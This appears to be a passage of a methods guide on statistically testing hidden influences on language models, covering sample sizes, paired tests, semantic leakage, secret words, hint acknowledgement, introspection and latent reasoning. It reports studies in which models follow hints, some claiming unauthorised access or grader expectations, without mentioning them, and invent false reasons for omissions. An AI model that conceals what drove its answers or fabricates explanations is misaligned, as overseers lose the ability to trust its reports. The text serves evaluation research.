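A strong context can hide a real influence. To avoid this, an observer can first run the items without the text under study and keep those on which the model's answers are split. The main test then needs new baseline answers, because some items will have looked split in the first run only by chance. The result will apply only to items on which the model's answers are split without the text.

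Log-odds can also show when a ceiling is not enough to explain a missing effect. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, three-quarters of the medical answers in a model's extra training were harmful. With written reasoning switched off, this model declined extra resources 30 points less often than a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, within the noise. The version trained on correct advice declined about 85% of the time with reasoning off and 96.6% with it on, so there was less room for a visible change with reasoning on. But a fall from 85% to 55% is about 1.5 in log-odds, and the same shift would take 96.6% down to about 86%, so most of the missing effect must have another cause. Observers who can switch reasoning on and off should test both settings.

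### How many items a test needs

Two conventions determine the size of most tests. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, usually set at 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the answers are either right or wrong and each condition uses its own items, the number of items per condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

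Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a rise from 45% to 51% takes about 1,080 items per condition, or 2,160 in all. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found an effect of this size with filler tokens.

Ambiguous items reduce the sample a test needs. By the same formula, a shift of 0.5 in log-odds takes about 250 items per condition to detect from a starting point of 50%, and about 1,670 from 95%. Near the ceiling, the effect of a given influence on the percentage shrinks faster than the sampling noise does. Kaplan's test illustrates the lower noise: it could detect a change of about 3 points where a model gave the expected answer 95% of the time, but only changes of 6.5 to 8 points where it did so 85% of the time.

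Using the same items in both conditions is usually much more efficient. Some items are easy under either version of the prompt and some are hard under both, and these differences cancel out when each item serves as its own comparison. What matters then is d, the share of items with different outcomes under the two versions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ d − (p₂ − p₁)² ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose that 16% of outcomes differ, with 11% of items changing from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. The net gain is still six points, but the formula now gives about 340 items, and a slightly more exact version gives just under 350. The size of the reduction depends on d. If the two outcomes for an item were no more alike than those for two unrelated items, about half would differ, and each condition would again need about 1,080 items. Observers can estimate d from a small pilot run. G*Power, a free program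 described in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, calculates the number of items from d and the ratio of the two kinds of change, here 11 to 5.

### The paired test

The standard test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes is McNemar's test. Suppose that an observer runs 400 items under both versions of a prompt, with these results:

| | Right under version 2 | Wrong under version 2 |
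|---|---|---|
| Right under version 1 | 160 | 20 |
| Wrong under version 1 | 44 | 176 |

The model gets 180 items right under version 1 (45%) and 204 under version 2 (51%). McNemar's test ignores the 336 items with the same outcome under both versions and looks only at the other 64. If the change in the prompt made no difference, these would be equally likely to go either way, like tosses of a fair coin. The expected split is 32 to 32, with a standard deviation of 4, so 44 is three standard deviations above what chance predicts. The usual formula gives the square of this:

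(44 − 20)² / (44 + 20) = 9

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. Someone who treated the same totals as coming from 800 separate items would get a p-value of about 0.09 and might conclude that the prompt had no effect.

When few outcomes differ, researchers often replace the formula with an exact calculation of the coin-toss probabilities. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that this exact test has considerably less power than the simple formula or a variant called the mid-p test. When the outcomes are log-probabilities or averages over repeated samples, the observer can instead take the difference between the two versions for each item and test whether the average difference is zero.

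Combining pairing with repeated sampling lets a test detect smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant without either technique, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many samples. The gain may be larger for two versions of a prompt on the same model, because their outcomes are often more similar than those of two different models.

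A test that is too small also exaggerates the effects it detects, because only unusually large differences reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two models' outcomes differ on 10% of items and the true gap in accuracy is two points. A test with 500 items has about a 25% chance of detecting this gap, and significant results overstate it by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the chance is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

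If a test finds no significant difference, the observer should report how large an effect it could have missed. Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. A range of two points either way is informative, but the observer can conclude little from a range of fifteen. Even a narrow range applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

### Wording, memorised items and model updates

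Small changes in wording can have larger effects than the process under study. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words, using some prompts that described the task and others that gave examples. Accuracy varied by as much as a factor of four. Answer format can matter too. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson in which nine models gave misaligned answers twice as often when the prompt asked for a structured data format.

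If two versions of a prompt differ in length, tone or layout as well as in the feature of interest, any of these differences could produce the whole effect. Even a well-matched pair may show an effect that depends on one particular phrasing, so Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question. The 30 questions on self-interest became 180 prompts, but he still counted them as 30 independent items because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree.

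Contamination, where test items appeared in the training data, causes a different problem because the model can recall a memorised answer instead of working it out. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5, when answering immediately, got 80–90% of problems right in several well-known mathematics collections and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Without memorisation, accuracy should be lower on harder problems, so he rejected these collections. He collected 907 problems from less familiar sources, and accuracy on these fell smoothly as difficulty rose. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the problems were uncontaminated, partly because Opus 4.5 itself rated their difficulty.

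When both versions of a prompt use the same items, memorisation tends to hide effects, because the model gets the memorised items right either way. It can also create a false effect if one version follows the familiar wording and the other disrupts it. New items are the best protection against both problems. Cai and colleagues adapted their items from published experiments, so they repeated their analyses without the items that the original papers quoted as examples, and the word-meaning result remained.

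A company can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Running both versions of a prompt in random order during the same session prevents such an update from being mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Running a fixed set of control prompts at the start and end can reveal changes in between. Even with fixed weights, Kaplan's results for an unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances.

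### Counting the evidence correctly

Repeated samples are easy to collect, but counting each one as a separate item overstates the precision of the result. Suppose an observer asks 20 questions 50 times each and gets 1,000 answers. If the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, as in Miller's example, the standard error of the average score is about 6.6 percentage points. Treating the answers as 1,000 independent items gives 1.6 points, about a quarter of the correct figure. Averaging the samples for each question first and then analysing the 20 averages avoids this error.

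Someone who wants to know whether one sentence affected the answer to one prompt needs only repeated samples of that prompt, with and without the sentence, but someone who wants to know how a model handles such sentences in general needs many different prompts. Cai and colleagues presented each item 1,000 times, which measures the models' behaviour on those items very precisely. But the word-meaning experiment had only 39 ambiguous words, so any conclusion about ambiguous words in general depends on those 39.

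Running many comparisons and reporting only the best one is another way to find effects that aren't there. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. Each additional wording, measure, model or scoring rule adds to the number of comparisons, including those the researcher tried and dropped. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest to be below 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails.

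Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this correction to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't pair the answers by question. A paired test might find some of these three gaps significant.

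Retesting a promising result on new items is a more direct safeguard. Kaplan first tried questions on seven kinds of behaviour, then wrote new questions for the two that showed the clearest changes. For one of these, self-interest, the drop was about 18 points in the first run and 12 in the second, so the effect was still clear but a third smaller.

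## Testing whether irrelevant or unmentioned input affects the answer

Researchers imitate the ignored ear in listening experiments by putting something into a prompt that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether it does. Some add an irrelevant word and look for traces of it in the output. Others add a hint, see whether the answer follows it, and then check whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning. The distractor experiments in CogLoadBench instead test whether extra text makes a task harder.

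### Irrelevant words that colour the output

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". When told that a man likes koalas and asked for his favourite food, it answered "eucalyptus leaves". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt influences the output more than its relevance warrants.

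The model might have made the man a bus driver anyway, so Gonen and colleagues paired each test prompt with a control prompt that leaves out the irrelevant sentence, in this case "He works as a". They then measured how similar the word "yellow" is to each of the two completions and scored the pair:

- 1 if the test completion is more similar to the word
- 0 if the control completion is more similar
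- ½ if there is no difference

The average score over all pairs is the Leak-Rate. If the word has no influence, either completion is equally likely to be the closer one, so the expected Leak-Rate is 50%.

Gonen and colleagues ran 109 handwritten prompts about colours, animals, food, songs, jobs and similar topics on 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten versions of Meta's Llama. Where possible, they took ten samples at each of four temperatures. They measured similarity with three programs that turn text into vectors and compare them. The models' average Leak-Rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the program. Llama versions tuned to follow instructions generally leaked more than the untuned ones. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged the completions, and the Leak-Rates based on their judgments were 72% for GPT-4o and 67% for the largest tuned Llama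 3 model.

A Leak-Rate of 72% could mean that the word affected only 44% of the answers. Suppose that the word affected a share L and always moved those answers closer to it, while the other comparisons split evenly. The Leak-Rate would then be L + (1 − L)/2, which is 72% when L is 44%.

Gonen and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is possible only if they counted repeated samples of the same prompt as separate observations. If each of the 109 prompts counts as one observation, a Leak-Rate of 72% is still at least 4.6 standard deviations above chance, and the lowest average, 61%, is more than two standard deviations above it.

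*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) repeated the test on four small versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and again found Leak-Rates above 50%. The 3-billion-parameter version had the highest rate on the original prompts, 83%, mostly because it tended to repeat words from the prompt. The measure counts such repetition as leakage even when it is sensible, as when a house is painted green and the next sentence mentions "a green house". The smallest models leaked less, partly because they often gave the same continuation whatever the first sentence said.

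Another objection is that the model, with no other information about the man, may be making a reasonable guess, since people who like yellow might be slightly more drawn to yellow buses. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by giving the preference to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested still had Leak-Rates well above 50%, and four leaked more when the names didn't match. The models can't have been inferring Michael's tastes from his other preferences, because the prompt gave none. They may still have treated koalas as the topic of the text, since writers seldom put unrelated sentences side by side.

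The same study found that merely mentioning something stereotypically linked to one gender can also shift a model's gender predictions. Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of "She" and "He" in four untuned models after sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", and compared them with the probabilities after a neutral sentence. The log-odds moved towards the stereotype by 0.66 on average, which would raise a 50% probability to about 66%. When the person shopped at the store instead of passing it, the shift was 0.81.

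### A secret that shapes a story

Telling a model not to mention a word does not reliably remove the word's influence on its output. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave frontier models of early 2026 a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, by default the same model in a fresh session, then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to choose which was written with a given word, so chance accuracy was 50%. This design needs no similarity score, and both stories come from prompts of the same form.

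The secret word never appeared in a story, but a reader choosing between two words identified the secret one 79% of the time for Llama 4 and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. One model whose secret word was "violin" described an old stringed instrument and its bow. The 420 trials per model provide less evidence than 420 independent trials would, because 15 words make only 105 pairs and each pair appeared four times, with the order and the target word swapped. The reported p-values treat the trials as independent. The effect also appeared with two other sets of words, which is better evidence that it is real.

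When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret word, accuracy fell well below chance (50%) for most of them, to 25% for Opus 4.6 and 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models avoided the word's associations so thoroughly that the other story looked like the better match. A score far below chance is as much evidence of influence as one far above it, so an observer should test for both.

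Short jokes showed no leakage, but Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Output that varies so little can't reveal whether the secret word influenced the model's processing. The same problem arose with listeners when the story had already settled the meaning of a sentence.

Pictures can also change how a model judges text. In *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models*, Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues (2025) asked four models that accept images to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and added an emoji that the task didn't need. When the emoji's mood was the opposite of the sentence's, accuracy fell in every model, from 91% to 16% in Phi-3.5.

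Their results also show that the log-probability of the correct word can be misleading on its own. With a matching emoji, Llama 3.2 was right 95% of the time, compared with 84% when the image was random noise, yet the average log-probability of the correct word fell by 0.83. This can happen when both "positive" and "negative" lose probability to other continuations and the wrong word loses more. To tell which answer the emoji favoured, an observer should therefore compare the two answers' probabilities, as log-odds do.

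A similar test works on image generators, even closed ones. *Follow the Flow* (2025) replaced a cue in the prompt with a neutral word. It counted a leak when the picture showed the intended sense of an ambiguous word only after the replacement, and it reports leaks in 26% of 110 prompts for Google's Nano Banana. Pictures vary between attempts, so some of these cases would occur by chance. We could estimate how many by counting the cases in which the replacement made the picture worse, as in McNemar's test.

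### Meaning or word association

The model may give the school bus answer only because "yellow" and "school bus" often occur together. Psychologists similarly ask whether word association alone explains why people recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor". *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) cites work by Digutsch and Kosinski as evidence that language models are at least as susceptible as people to priming that depends only on words and their associations.

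Gonen and colleagues used some prompts containing idioms, and these favour the simpler explanation. After a sentence in which a woman gave someone "the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 made the envelope of a later invitation bright green. The sentence is about permission, so a model that used only its meaning would have no reason to choose green. Children's names had a similar effect. GPT-4o set a story about a girl named Coral by the sea, among shells, crabs and dolphins.

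The effect also occurs across languages, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that the model merely links one English spelling to another. When the sentence about koalas was in Hebrew or Chinese and the rest of the prompt was in English, GPT-4o still answered "eucalyptus leaves". Human judges found Leak-Rates of 71% to 78% for prompts wholly or partly in these languages. The model seems to associate concepts in a form that several languages share, although it could have learned some of these associations from text that mixes languages.

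In the secret-word experiment, an instruction could reverse the word's effect. When told to avoid the theme of "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car. Simple association with the word would have made every story more patient, so the model must have combined the word with the instruction. But the instruction also made the word relevant, so the result is weaker evidence about words that have no bearing on the task.

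Two changes to the yellow prompt would better distinguish word association from an understanding of the sentence. With "He can't stand yellow", word association would still make school bus drivers more common in the answers, while understanding the sentence would make them less common. With "He likes the colour of ripe lemons", an increase in school bus drivers would suggest that the model had worked out the colour, whereas an increase in greengrocers would suggest an association with lemons. Cai and colleagues used a synonym condition with the same logic to separate a word's effect from its topic's. Existing leakage results show that the irrelevant word affected the output, often at the level of concepts, but they are weak evidence that the model understood the sentence containing it.

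### Hints missing from the written reasoning

Leakage studies don't usually ask the model what influenced it. Experiments with hints come closer to the dissociation criteria from psychology because they compare the hint's effect with the reasons the model writes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading features to difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the correct answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern, and in others, an apparent authority suggested an answer. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

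In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

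Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the six types of hint added text to the prompt, and a language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it.

| What the hint claims | Answers that switched to the hint | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
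| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The remaining type reordered the options so that the target always came first. It produced only 186 switches, and it added no sentence for a model to acknowledge.

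Across the five text hints, acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as reporting a hint. Young also scored the answers with a procedure that first searched for key phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and used a panel of language models only when it found none. This raised the rate for the professor hint from 54% to 97%. A model may mention the professor's opinion, derive the same answer from supposed facts about the subject, and never say that the opinion determined its answer. Whether this counts as a report depends on whether the observer wants to know if the hint was present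 or if it affected the answer.

Whether an observer finds a mention of the hint also depends on whether they can read the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer. In 55% of them the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 12% it appeared in neither, so the final answer did not mention the hint in 67% of cases. Users of closed services that withhold the reasoning can check only the final answer.

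### Answers that would have changed anyway

Models sometimes change their answers at random, and some of these changes match the hint by chance. The hint didn't cause these changes, so a chain of thought that credited it would be false. If the observer counts these answers as influenced by the hint, the measured rate of acknowledgement will be too low.

The other wrong options offer a way to estimate how often this happens. Take questions with k options for which the model's answer without the hint isn't the hinted one. Let h be the number of answers that switch to the hinted option, o the number that switch to any other option, and a the number of switches to the hinted option whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. There are k − 2 other options to switch to. If accidental switches favour no option, about o/(k − 2) of them land on the hinted one, and the corrected rate is

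a / [ h − o/(k − 2) ]

The following invented counts apply this to a strong and a weak hint, each tested on 1,000 questions with four options.

| | Strong hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the hinted option (h) | 240 | 60 |
| Switches to the two other options (o) | 60 | 60 |
| Expected accidental switches to the hinted option | 30 | 30 |
| Switches due to the hint | 210 | 30 |
| Acknowledgements (a) | 84 | 12 |
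| Uncorrected rate | 35% | 20% |
| Corrected rate | 40% | 40% |

The model acknowledges both hints equally often. Without the correction, it appears to conceal the weak hint more often because accidental switches make up a larger share of that hint's cases.

The calculation assumes that accidental switches are spread evenly, which is doubtful because some wrong answers are more likely than others. It is safer to run every question a second time without the hint and count how many answers switch to the hinted option. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match with the hinted answer is unlikely, and counting only answers that were correct before the hint and changed to the hinted wrong answer.

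Young's rule for identifying influenced answers does not correct for accidental switches, so it may understate how often models acknowledge the supposed earlier answer, the text hint with the lowest rate. Reordering the options changed 186 answers in nearly 6,000 runs. That is a rough upper limit on accidental switches, since the new order may have influenced some of those answers. If 186 of the 650 switches towards the supposed earlier answer were accidental, its acknowledgement rate would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. The same correction would raise the professor hint's rate from 54% to about 59%, and the supposed earlier answer would still have the lowest rate.

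Repeated sampling measures the effect of a hint more directly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) ran small versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 up to 500 times per question, with and without a note saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. When that answer's starting probability was between 10% and 90%, the note raised its log-odds by a roughly constant amount on average for each source. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly the same.

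Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 150 of 500 runs without the hint and in 250 of 500 with it. The hint accounts for about 100 of those 250 answers, but we can't tell which 100. This is a reason not to label any single reply as influenced when the model sometimes gives the same answer without the hint. If 60 of the 250 chains of thought credit the hint, the uncorrected acknowledgment rate is 24% (60 of 250), and the corrected rate is about 60% (60 of the 100 attributed to the hint).

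A hint can also be legitimate evidence, so a model that follows a professor's suggestion may be behaving sensibly. Guo and colleagues tested this by stating how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its suggestion shouldn't affect the answer. A suggestion from a source that is never right should make the model less likely to choose that option. Qwen and Gemma still moved towards the suggested answer in both cases, although they moved away from an option when the prompt said directly that it was wrong. Their response to hints evidently isn't just a reasonable use of the information.

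### Asking the model afterwards

A hint that changes a model's answers meets only part of the dissociation criteria. The observer also has to ask the model directly about the hint, because a single chain of thought can leave out things the model could report, as the passers-by's first answers about the basketball did.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models questions such as who the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century were. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence that gave a reason to leave him out into the model's reasoning, as though the model had written it. Across 50 such questions, the expected name then appeared in 7% to 44% of the lists, depending on the model and the reason given.

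Afterwards they asked why the name was missing. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in 1% to 18% of replies. When the reason was milder, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 14% of replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 35% and Qwen3-235B in 71%. The other replies usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a variety of fields.

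These figures may understate disclosure somewhat. Hao and colleagues report as many follow-up questions as altered runs, which suggests they also asked when the name was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. This could affect the figures for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the name in 26% to 44% of runs, but hardly those for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always dropped it. Inserted reasoning also differs from a hint in the prompt. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, the models attributed the omission to the user's request.

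An observer can ask the model about an ordinary hint in stages, starting with an open question ("What led you to this answer?"), then a more pointed one ("Did anything besides the question itself affect your choice?"), and finally one that names the hint. The observer should ask each question in a fresh copy of the original exchange, so that an earlier question doesn't give away the answer to a later one. The observer also needs to know whether the service keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, because without it the model can only reconstruct its reasons.

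Naming the hint creates a different problem, because the model can reread it in the prompt. An observer can control for this by asking the model the same thing about cases where the hint had no effect. Guo and colleagues found that answers to some questions are much easier to sway than others, and that questions strongly affected by one source tend to be strongly affected by the others. An observer could use repeated sampling to pick 100 questions that a hint sways strongly and 100 that it barely affects. The model's statements would contain a good deal of information about the hint's influence if it said the hint mattered in 70 cases from the first group and 10 from the second, but none if it said so in 70 cases from each.

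### How far to trust a model's account of itself

Even a well-designed question is useful only if the model's answer depends on what happened inside the model. Researchers with internal access can test this by creating an internal state and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produces in a Claude model, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's layers during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" this way and asked whether it detected one.

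Lindsey sets four conditions for counting a report as introspection:

- It is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- The model didn't infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represented the fact that it was in that state before saying so.

Lindsey's evidence for the last condition is indirect. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection.

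To an outside observer, a "yes" is therefore far more informative than a "no". Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection and that the model plainly denies every injection it fails to report. After a denial, the chance that there was an injection is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, only slightly below the 50% chance before the model was asked. By this measure, the model's reports fall far short of the requirement that they capture everything.

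The experiment also gave the model unusual help by explaining what to look for. When researchers asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

Models can also report a state and invent its cause. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When the researchers had also injected the activation pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Because the injection changed Claude's answer, the answer did depend on its internal state.

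Work on other models suggests that noticing an injection and knowing what it contains are separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main test on two very large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B claimed a detection in 54% of coherent replies, but the rate of correct names did not exceed 14% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, 75% of the time it said "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its mistakes should have resembled the injected concept, but they didn't.

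Some of these detections were also spurious. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when asked whether researchers had injected a thought into a different model. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of replies. Lederman and Mahowald still found that it said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so they conclude that a real signal exists at those layers. But an observer couldn't use a signal that something is unusual to identify which sentence in a prompt changed the answer.

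A model can also deny having information that it has. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into the stored states of an earlier turn, then stopped injecting before asking about them. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. An observer who saw only sampled replies would need about 39,000 per condition to detect that difference, by the sample-size formula for separate groups. Yet the middle layers contained a clear signal, which weakened in the last few layers.

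When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found no wording that suited every model. The same document reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%. If a hint changes a model's answers and the model denies it, an observer should therefore publish the exact questions and claim only that the model did not report the influence when asked those questions.

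## Testing for reasoning without written steps

Tests of immediate answering require a model to reply without writing out any reasoning. Researchers use them to look for an intermediate result that the model didn't write, whereas they use experiments with hints to look for an influence that it didn't mention. The tests rely on questions that a model could hardly answer without the intermediate result.

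Brauer and colleagues put questions of this kind to DeepSeek V3. One asked for the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h". The argument from correct answers to a hidden step has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reaching the answer takes an intermediate result, here the name Chandigarh.
2. No text available to the model contains that result.
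3. The model answers such questions correctly more often than shortcuts would allow.
4. The model's internal computation therefore used information equivalent to that result.

### The argument applied to one question

A model might answer without thinking of Chandigarh, though a person would have to. When a place and its capital share a name, as Luxembourg does, the model can take the letter straight from the question. Brauer and colleagues therefore left out places that share all or most of their name with their capital. For Haryana, the model could skip the capital only if it had memorised a link between the state and the letter "h", and few texts would state one. The model therefore plausibly needs the capital, but this is a judgment about the training text, which an outside observer usually can't search.

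It's easier to check whether the name appears in the text, because the observer can search the prompt, including any worked examples, and everything the model wrote before its answer. But a closed service may have let the model reason in text that the observer never received.

A single "h" proves very little, because a model could guess it. The observer needs a success rate over many questions and an estimate of how often shortcuts would succeed. DeepSeek V3 got 61% of 637 letter questions right, some of them about the names of chemical elements. Suppose that the model uses the intermediate result on a share L of the questions and always gets these right, while shortcuts get a share s of the others right. Its accuracy p is then L + (1 − L)s, which gives

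L = (p − s) / (1 − s)

If shortcuts succeed 20% of the time, an accuracy of 61% means the model used the intermediate result on about half the questions. If shortcuts succeed 50% of the time, it did so on 22%.

Estimating s is the hard part. Scoring each answer against the correct answer to a different question shows how often the model could succeed by guessing common letters, such as the "a" at the end of many capitals. This doesn't measure the effect of memorised links, which can be large. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed questions with direct shortcuts.

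The conclusion includes the word "equivalent" because a right answer doesn't show how the model represented the information. When Brauer and colleagues searched inside the models for the names of cities and elements, they accepted Chinese names as well as English ones, because the models often used Chinese internally.

Arithmetic questions are much harder to answer with shortcuts. Brauer and colleagues asked models to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Because a hundred elements make 4,950 pairs, few of the sums are likely to appear in any text. A model that always guessed the most common sum would be right about 1% of the time. When answering immediately, DeepSeek V3 was right 21% of the time, and Kimi K2, a larger open-weights model from Moonshot AI, was right 27% of the time.

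### Facts that no training text combines

Researchers can rule out memorised combinations by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on made-up facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

They made 693 such chains of two facts. For 450 of them, the training data also contained the combined question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models to connect facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts, and they tested the models on the combined questions.

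The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question. This is stronger negative evidence than wrong answers alone, because probabilities can show effects too small to change the answer.

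The models may have failed because they stored the two facts in the wrong order of layers, as could happen in the spider example. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed at chance, and it stayed there when they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally while it read the question.

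Balesni and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from using "Hay" in two roles. The sentence about Russ trains the model to produce "Hay", while the sentence about Showing trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal pattern that makes the model write "Hay" may not trigger the memory of where Hay was born. Written reasoning solves this problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as input. This explanation fits the results, but they present it as speculation.

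Llama did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document. That is weaker evidence of a hidden step, since training on a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach the model to go directly from one to the other. Llama also did better than chance when the prompt contained the two facts among ten other pairs, but then it only had to find the word "Hay" in the prompt.

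The clearest positive result came from questions that required combining an invented fact with a real one. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No text could have linked her to Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model knew the invented fact over 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the combined question correctly without written steps about 20% of the time. Assuming that knowing one fact was independent of knowing the other, the model knew both about 64% of the time, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

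The names may have helped in some sets. Another invented fact was a person's country of birth, such as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname doesn't help the model infer someone's favourite programming language.

Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. The training text may have used "Scala" many times both as an answer and as the subject of further statements, so that one internal pattern came to serve both roles. An observer who had seen only the failure with two invented facts would have wrongly concluded that models can't take hidden steps.

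### Larger models and longer chains

Greenblatt's tests on real facts gave much higher scores. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions right in its best condition. Brauer and colleagues report that in the same work it got 18% of three-step questions right, and 34% when a count from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer.

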